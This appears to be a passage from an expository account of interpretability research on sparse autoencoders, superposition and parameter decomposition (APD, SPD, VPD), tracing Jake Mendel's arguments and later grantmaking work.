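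Scherlis accepted the main argument in a later review but objected to one concession in it. Mendel had allowed a "more sophisticated" supporter of superposition to specify the correlations between features. Scherlis said this concedes the whole argument, because a full set of correlations is nearly equivalent to the directions themselves. In the example of the days of the week, the 21 pairwise cosines determine the circle, except for how it is rotated or reflected.

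The objection is right if "correlation" means the cosine between two directions, but the version of superposition it saves explains very little. With 100 million features there are about 5 × 10¹⁵ pairs, while the decoder matrix for a 10,000-dimensional space has only 10¹² entries, so the table of cosines is harder to digest than the decoder matrix. Mendel was unsure whether he could claim to understand a large correlation matrix. If "correlation" instead means how often two features are active together, it may not determine the geometry. The team that found the circles also tried grouping features by how often they fired together, and this didn't yield the interesting groups that cosine similarity had.

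### A test with artificial activations

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) nearly carried out Mendel's rebuilding test in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They asked whether a real activation is just a "bag" of SAE features, in which case a similar set of features could replace the original set. For each real activation, they swapped every active feature for another that fires about equally often and kept the values. In a second version, they also chose each replacement so that its cosine similarity with the strongest feature matched that of the feature it replaced.

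They then moved real activation vectors towards these artificial ones in steps of 0.5 and recorded the step at which the final layer changed fastest. The last column gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is 0 when two sets of results have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap.

| Moving towards | Average step of fastest change | Distance from real activations |
|---|---|---|
| Real activations | 41.1 | 0 |
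| Features matched for frequency and cosine | 43.5 | 0.11 |
| Features matched for frequency only | 49.6 | 0.28 |
| Random vectors with matching covariance | 52.5 | 0.45 |

Matching the cosines removed most of the difference from real activations, as one would expect from Mendel's argument. Part of this improvement came from distance, because the vectors matched only for frequency lay further from the starting points. The improvement was smaller when Giglemiani and colleagues accounted for this. Neither method produced plateaus as pronounced as those around real activations.

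Mendel imagined a test that moved the feature directions while the same features fired on the same text. Giglemiani and colleagues instead kept the directions and changed which features fired. Swapping features at random can combine topics that never occur together, and matching cosines may partly fix that. So the result is good evidence that relationships between features matter, but it can't separate the effect of where their directions lie from the effect of their tendency to fire together.

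### What could fill the gap

Mendel saw three possible outcomes in the search for the missing explanation. First, there might be no general theory, only separate explanations for individual structures such as a circle or a tetrahedron. He found this quite plausible but thought it was too early to give up on a general theory. Second, a theory of how features are arranged might be added to superposition. He thought the nearest existing idea was a tree, built by tracing how features split as dictionaries grow, but he couldn't see how a tree would explain a circle. Bloom thought both could be true, with a tree describing the whole space and circles describing small regions of it.

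Engels and colleagues had already proposed another such addition in the early version of the circle paper. In their revised hypothesis, activations are still sums of many sparse features, but a feature can occupy a small subspace instead of one direction. A feature counts as truly two-dimensional only if it can't be split into two independent features or two that never occur together. The 2025 version cites Mendel among those whose discussion helped separate the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they add up. The revised hypothesis accounts for the circle as a unit but not for how the subspaces are arranged relative to one another, which Mendel also wanted explained.

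He gave "quite substantial probability" to the third possibility, that a new theory would replace superposition. He supported it with a thought experiment about a space in which every sentence on the internet is a point and the distance between points is their difference in meaning. A sentence about blue boats lies near sentences about other blue things and near sentences about boats. A clustering algorithm would find a "blue" cluster and a "boat" cluster, and both would be easy to name. But the clusters exist because the world contains many blue things and many boats, and the space itself is organised by distance in meaning. If training an SAE is like clustering, SAEs might work well on a network that doesn't compute with the directions they find.

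He qualified this in a footnote, saying that as SAEs get better at reconstruction and description, fewer rival theories can explain their success, and it becomes more likely that their features are the best account. The imperfections of 2024 SAEs left room for rival theories. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that larger dictionaries alone won't fix these imperfections quickly. A linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the SAE error vector, and larger SAEs mostly have trouble reconstructing the same passages as smaller ones. Errors this regular look more like something the method systematically misses than like leftover noise.

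Mendel suggested four ways to look for a better theory. Researchers could study the features of large SAEs, which guarantees relevance to real models. They could determine the shape of a representation by other means and then check how an SAE decomposes it. They could reverse-engineer toy models with a known correct explanation, such as networks trained to emulate logic circuits. Or they could work on theory directly, for example by constructing spaces that an SAE reconstructs perfectly but that are best described in some other way. He thought toy models were underrated, because even large disagreements about geometry are hard to settle in a language model. He thought it was not insane to believe either that geometry doesn't matter at all or that it means SAEs have achieved almost nothing. He was least confident about pursuing theory alone.

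In September 2024 Mendel posted a more concrete proposal under his forum name, jake_mendel. A language model first looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which has one learned vector per token. An SAE with more directions than tokens could reconstruct this matrix perfectly by giving every token its own direction, but this would explain nothing about why the vectors lie where they do. The usual account of superposition, in which the network computes features and then stores them, also fits badly here because no computation comes before the embedding.

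Mendel proposed searching directly for the best sparse description of the matrix, which is feasible for so few vectors, and checking whether the remaining error shrinks during training. He also wanted to train GPT-2 from scratch with fixed random embeddings and see how much worse it performs. If it did much worse, and the error of the sparse description did not tend to zero, he would conclude that the matrix contains important structure outside the superposition hypothesis. This is a better test than making more maps of features, because it checks whether the model needs the placement.

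### Features of the activations or features of the model

In January 2025, Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq, writing at Apollo, turned the worry behind the thought experiment into a broader argument. They argued that studying one layer's activations in isolation may be doomed, and that methods such as SAEs tend to find features of the activations, which may not be features of the model. Mendel was not an author, but he had made a related point in a footnote, that a dataset contains far more structure than a model uses and a method may pick out structure other than what the model computes with.

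One of Chughtai and Bushnaq's examples has four objects: a red square, a blue square, a red circle and a blue circle. Suppose later layers read colour and shape separately. If "red" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, an SAE that uses them has two active features and a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single "red square" direction reproduces the same vector with one active feature and a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours four compound features, although the model uses colour and shape separately. Training can also favour separate features when the model uses compound ones. If three colour features and three shape features are active, the compound description needs nine features and the separate one only six. In both cases, they argued, sparsity determines which features the SAE learns, regardless of what later layers do.

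Curves raise a similar problem. Suppose activations of length 1 are spread continuously around a circle and an SAE has seven evenly spaced directions. To represent a point midway between two directions, the SAE uses both, each with a value of 0.555, for a total of 1.11. An extra direction at that point would lower the total to 1. With 100 directions, adding another lowers the total by at most about 0.0005, but the reduction never reaches zero, so a bigger dictionary can keep dividing the circle into narrower slices. Engels and colleagues expected SAEs to cover two-dimensional features in this way, so they searched for groups of similar directions. Chughtai and Bushnaq added that a model might divide the same curve into 100 pieces while the SAE divides it into 500, and that the activations alone aren't enough to determine which pieces the model uses.

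Readers disputed the conclusion more than the examples. One argued that knowing a model represents "red square" is useful even if it handles "red" and "square" separately, and that researchers can check a feature by its effect on the output. The authors answered that the same defence would justify reading raw neurons, which reproduce the activations with no error. They thought the whole job was to work out the model's features from its later computations. The critic replied that SAE features have a value neurons lack because people can understand them, although he doubted how often this was true in practice.

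The two sides wanted different things. A compound feature does little harm if the goal is a readable summary, but finding the model's own variables requires information from outside the layer, perhaps from the weights. Another reply suggested controls that would help both sides, such as altering a feature and watching the output, or repeating the analysis on a network with random weights. The authors agreed that their argument was not conclusive.

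### Results on practical tasks

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results with SAEs on practical tasks and gave the method lower priority. In one test, the team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training data. A linear probe, a single direction fitted to labelled activations, did better than probes built on SAE features.

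This result is stronger evidence against SAEs than for Mendel's argument about geometry, because the linear probe that worked also treats a concept as one direction. The SAE's list of directions failed, which fits the complaint that a dictionary chosen for sparsity may not contain the variables a user cares about. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought it was a mistake to blame SAEs in particular. He saw the results as a limit of interpretability in general, on a task where there had been no strong reason to expect it to help. One participant in the discussion still valued SAEs for making partial sense of activations, but grouped them with clustering algorithms and did not expect them to discover the directions a language model actually uses.

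## From activations to weights, and what to fund, from October 2024

Mendel and his colleagues at Apollo had turned from studying activations to studying weights before Google DeepMind reported those results. They began with theory in October 2024, when Mendel and Lucius Bushnaq published *Circuits in Superposition*, a month before Mendel joined Open Philanthropy. The paper extends the work on pairwise ANDs to arbitrary computations.

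### Packing small networks into a large one

Bushnaq and Mendel described how to build one large network that does the tasks of T small networks, when at most k of the small networks are needed on any given input. Each small network gets its own random directions in the large network's main activation vector, and each of its neurons is copied across several of the large network's neurons. Many small networks therefore share each large neuron, and one sometimes receives a value meant for another. Averaging over the copies recovers the right value as long as few of them are wrong at the same time, much as it did for the ANDs.

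Overlap between the random directions sets the limit. A small network with no input of its own still picks up a faint signal from the active ones. If the large network is D wide and each small one is d wide, the number that fit is roughly

T ≈ (D/d)² / k

ignoring logarithmic factors. With D = 10,000, d = 10 and k = 10, that is 100,000 small networks, against 1,000 if each had its own neurons. The number of weights in a layer also grows as the square of its width, so capacity depends on how many weights the large network has, not how many neurons.

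That figure overstates how useful the construction is, because at the limit the interference is as large as the signal. Interference grows as the square root of T, so cutting it to a tenth of the signal means cutting T a hundredfold. If the unstated constants are 1, that leaves 1,000 small networks in this example, which is no more than would fit without superposition, though superposition would still help in much wider networks.

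The mathematics also contained a mistake. A reader calculated that the noise would grow too much from layer to layer, and in June 2025 *Circuits in Superposition 2* confirmed this and offered a repair. Active circuits leak signal into idle ones, whose weights pass the leak on as noise in the next layer. The repaired version lets neurons from two different circuits share at most one large neuron, and assumes that idle circuits ignore small disturbances. Keeping the error below the signal for every circuit on every input then limits T to about (D/d)²/k², or 10,000 in the example.

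*Rotations in Superposition* tested the repaired framework in December 2025 with hand-set weights that rotate many two-dimensional inputs. According to a comment beneath the post, the framework works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004, so a network small enough to run on a laptop can use little superposition. At that threshold, the large network must be more than 250 times as wide as the small ones for shared neurons to let it hold any extra circuits.

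The capacity limit still matters for interpretability. Activation space can hold far more features than it has dimensions, but a network cannot carry out more separate operations than it has weights, because each operation takes some information to specify. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* independently supports this by proving that, for a broad class of problems, computing m features takes at least on the order of m log m parameters.

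In the construction, the large network's weights are also the sum of the weights that implement each small network. Someone decomposing them would look for a limited number of parts that add up to the known weights, whereas an SAE's dictionary can keep growing. The parts need not be single directions, because a circuit can use a multidimensional representation internally, such as a circle. A circuit can also spread over several layers, so a researcher who looks at one layer may find only half-finished calculations. These are reasons to make circuits in the weights the unit of explanation. But the argument relies on a network designed to make proofs easy, and Bushnaq and Mendel did not know whether real data are sparse in a way that would lead training to produce such circuits.

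### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Apollo was already trying to recover the parts from trained networks. The result, in January 2025, was attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), by Braun and colleagues, with Mendel as one of five authors. APD writes all of a network's weights as one vector θ and looks for parameter components P₁, P₂, …, P_C, each as long as θ. It trains them on three terms:

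faithfulness = ‖θ − (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C)‖²

minimality = D(f(x, θ), f(x, κ))

simplicity = the sum of σᵖ over all singular values σ of the kept components

loss = faithfulness + β × minimality + α × simplicity

Here f(x, θ) is the network's output on input x, κ is the sum of the few components kept for that input, and D measures how far apart two outputs are. The constants α and β set the relative weight of the terms.

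A network with two weights shows what the first two terms do. Suppose it computes 3x₁ + 2x₂, so θ = (3, 2), and the input is (1, 0). The components (3, 0) and (0, 2) add up to θ, and keeping only the first gives the right output, 3. Two copies of (1.5, 1) also add up to θ, but keeping only one gives 1.5. If the method may keep only one component, the minimality term favours the first split.

To select which components to keep, APD estimates how much the output would change without each one. For each weight, it multiplies the gradient (the rate at which the output changes as that weight changes) by the component's value for that weight, then adds up the results. In the example, the gradient is (1, 0), so the component (3, 0) scores 3 and (0, 2) scores 0. For a network with several outputs, the score is the root mean square of these sums across the outputs. APD then keeps the highest-scoring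 components, up to a number the researcher chose in advance.

The simplicity term penalises matrix rank, which is the number of independent directions a matrix acts on. Singular values measure how strongly the matrix acts along each direction. Because the power p is less than 1, the penalty is lower when a component is concentrated in fewer directions. With p = ½, one singular value of 4 gives a penalty of 2, while two singular values of 2 give a penalty of 2.8.

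Someone could cheat on these terms by taking a hundred specialist networks that have nothing to do with the target's workings, then adding a last component that brings the total to θ. Each input would then need only one specialist. Braun and colleagues therefore also required that removing any combination of the unused components, even partly, leave the output unchanged. Checking every combination is infeasible, so APD uses the gradient scores as an approximation.

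They tried the method on four small networks:

| Toy model | Size | What APD found |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | 5 features in 2 dimensions; 40 features in 10 dimensions | One component per feature, with almost exactly the right direction but 6 to 11% too short |
| Compressed computation | 100 functions, 50 neurons in one layer | One component per function, though some also computed part of a second |
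| Computation across layers | 100 functions, 25 neurons in each of two layers | Similar, but more components computed two functions |
| Hand-coded network | 4 trigonometric functions, 10 neurons each, spread over two layers | Roughly one component per function, with some weights in the wrong component |

In the compressed computation model, each function was x + ReLU(x) for one of 100 inputs. When the team removed half the components at random, the output barely changed as long as the components for the active inputs stayed. The exceptions were mostly components that also computed part of a second function. Mendel built the hand-coded network, which proved the hardest to decompose. Small changes to the settings ruined the decomposition, and the published result was hand-picked from many runs.

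Braun and colleagues hoped that components would also explain feature geometry. For instance, an SAE feature for Einstein points in a similar direction to features for physics. They suggested that the network applies the same physics-related mechanisms to all of these features. If so, a list of mechanisms would explain why the directions are similar. This would directly address Mendel's complaint about SAEs, but they didn't test it in any of their four experiments.

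### Cost, settings and a disputed toy model

APD was impractical for anything larger. Each component is as big as the whole network, so in the worst case the resources needed grow as the square of the number of weights. Results also depended heavily on how many components the method kept. In the compressed computation model, an average of one input was active at a time. Keeping an average of 1.28 components spread some functions over several components, while keeping 1 produced more components that handled two functions each. In a real network, nobody knows the right number in advance.

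*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed both problems that June. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, each the product of a column vector and a row vector. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, a full component takes a million numbers and a rank-one piece takes 2,000. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, so circuits in superposition can still have separate pieces.

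SPD also weakens pieces during training instead of using gradients to estimate the effect of removing them. Small helper networks assign each piece an importance between 0 and 1 for each input. SPD then multiplies the piece by a random number between its importance and 1, so a piece with importance 0.2 keeps between 20% and 100% of its strength. Training penalises both changes to the output and high importance, so a piece can keep a high importance only on inputs where weakening it would change the output. The researcher no longer has to fix the number of active pieces.

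On the superposition models, SPD's pieces had the right lengths to within about 1%. It also handled a three-layer network that computed 102 functions with 51 neurons, where APD had struggled. But the two methods gave different results on the compressed computation model. APD had split the network's output weights into 100 parts, one per function, while SPD found that these weights acted as a single block, whatever the input. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the APD result was wrong, probably because of a badly chosen number of components, and said they had originally been unsure which answer to expect. Toy models are supposed to have known answers, but for this part of the network the team had been getting the answer from the method they were testing.

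A more basic problem with the same model emerged that month. If it computed 50 of its 100 functions perfectly and ignored the rest, its average squared error would be about 0.083 per active function. The trained network achieved about 0.06, so it seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons by sharing neurons between functions. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the improvement to a direct path from input to output, which passed through fixed random directions. These directions overlapped slightly, so each output received a little of every other input, and the neurons lowered the error by compensating for this mixing. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without it. When the researchers moved a trained network to a version with no mixing, its error rose to 0.083 or more.

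Braun and colleagues had suspected something like this, which is why they called the task "compressed computation" and not computation in superposition. The finding doesn't undo their decomposition of the input weights, which SPD largely reproduced. But it means neither method had yet been shown to separate circuits that compute in superposition, although both could separate features stored in superposition.

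Squared error may have been part of the problem. Mendel had pointed out earlier that it can reward a network for ignoring entries it should get right. In 2026 researchers trained a network of 50 neurons to compute the ReLUs of 100 inputs, without the direct path, and used the fourth power of each error to penalise large errors more heavily. The network learned all 100 about equally well and gave each input its own set of five to seven neurons, much like the random sets in Hänni and colleagues' construction. With squared error, it still learned half the functions and ignored the rest. *Computation in Superposition* describes another trained network, which recognises valid pairs of first and last names and partly uses the same mechanism as a hand-built one. Small networks can therefore learn to compute in superposition, which was in doubt when Mendel was working on the theory.

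### Decomposing a language model

In spring 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which Mendel did not co-author, applied parameter decomposition to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, about half as many as GPT-2 small. Earlier work had decomposed only a single layer of GPT-2 small.

The new method, VPD, keeps SPD's rank-one pieces but tests them more strictly. SPD weakens supposedly unimportant pieces at random, so it may miss a rare combination that breaks the model. VPD searches for the combinations that do the most damage and trains the decomposition to withstand them. This is much closer to the original requirement that unused parts be removable in any combination.

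VPD's pieces were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input. They split less and gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active parts. Some ran across several attention heads, which had been hard to untangle with earlier methods. The paper also traces how the model chooses gendered pronouns and closes brackets, and describes rewriting by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions.

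The hand edit is particularly good evidence because the authors used their account of the weights to predict what a change would do, then made the change. It is still one demonstration in a small model. When the authors announce the work, they call parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but this is a forecast, and a large model might behave differently. They also concede in a footnote to the paper that one would first have to accept that networks outside the toy setting have "true" mechanisms at all. Even a useful decomposition that passes every test may not be the only good one.

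### From research to grantmaking

Mendel left research before APD was finished, and by February 2025 he was helping to decide what others should work on. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the funding guide he co-wrote, uses a star to mark favoured topics and a dagger to mark those where proposals must meet a high bar.

One starred topic would use SAEs in a way that doesn't require them to have found the model's own variables. Adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and then trains it not to. Newer methods search for internal activations that cause the misbehaviour, so they don't have to find the inputs. But the search has to stay among activations that real inputs could produce, so current methods look only in a small ball around known activation vectors. Open Philanthropy pointed out that rare, serious misbehaviour may come from activations far outside that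 ball. The guide proposed using SAE features to limit the search instead, perhaps also taking account of which features fire together, and cited Giglemiani and colleagues' attempt to build realistic activations. Their swaps had shown that an arbitrary set of features poorly imitates a real activation, so the relationships Mendel found missing from SAE explanations would matter here too.

By November 2025 he was enthusiastic about the new job. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* he argued that getting better proposals is a larger part of a grantmaker's work than choosing among those that arrive. As an example, he described how the researcher Jason Gross had asked him for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. Mendel encouraged him to plan something larger, and eventually gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to start a project in formal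 software verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that programs do what they should. They later founded a company, Theorem.

The team had made $40 million in grants the previous year and expected to make over $140 million in 2025, with only three people investigating grants. Mendel was recruiting and so had reason to promote the job, but a colleague supported his claims about his own field in a comment on the post. The colleague thought that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and less useful grants in interpretability and theory, and that funding dozens of projects had done far more for both areas than his own research could have. The funder, Coefficient Giving, also helped pay for *Rotations in Superposition*, which continued the work Mendel had left, but the available record does not show whether he handled that grant.
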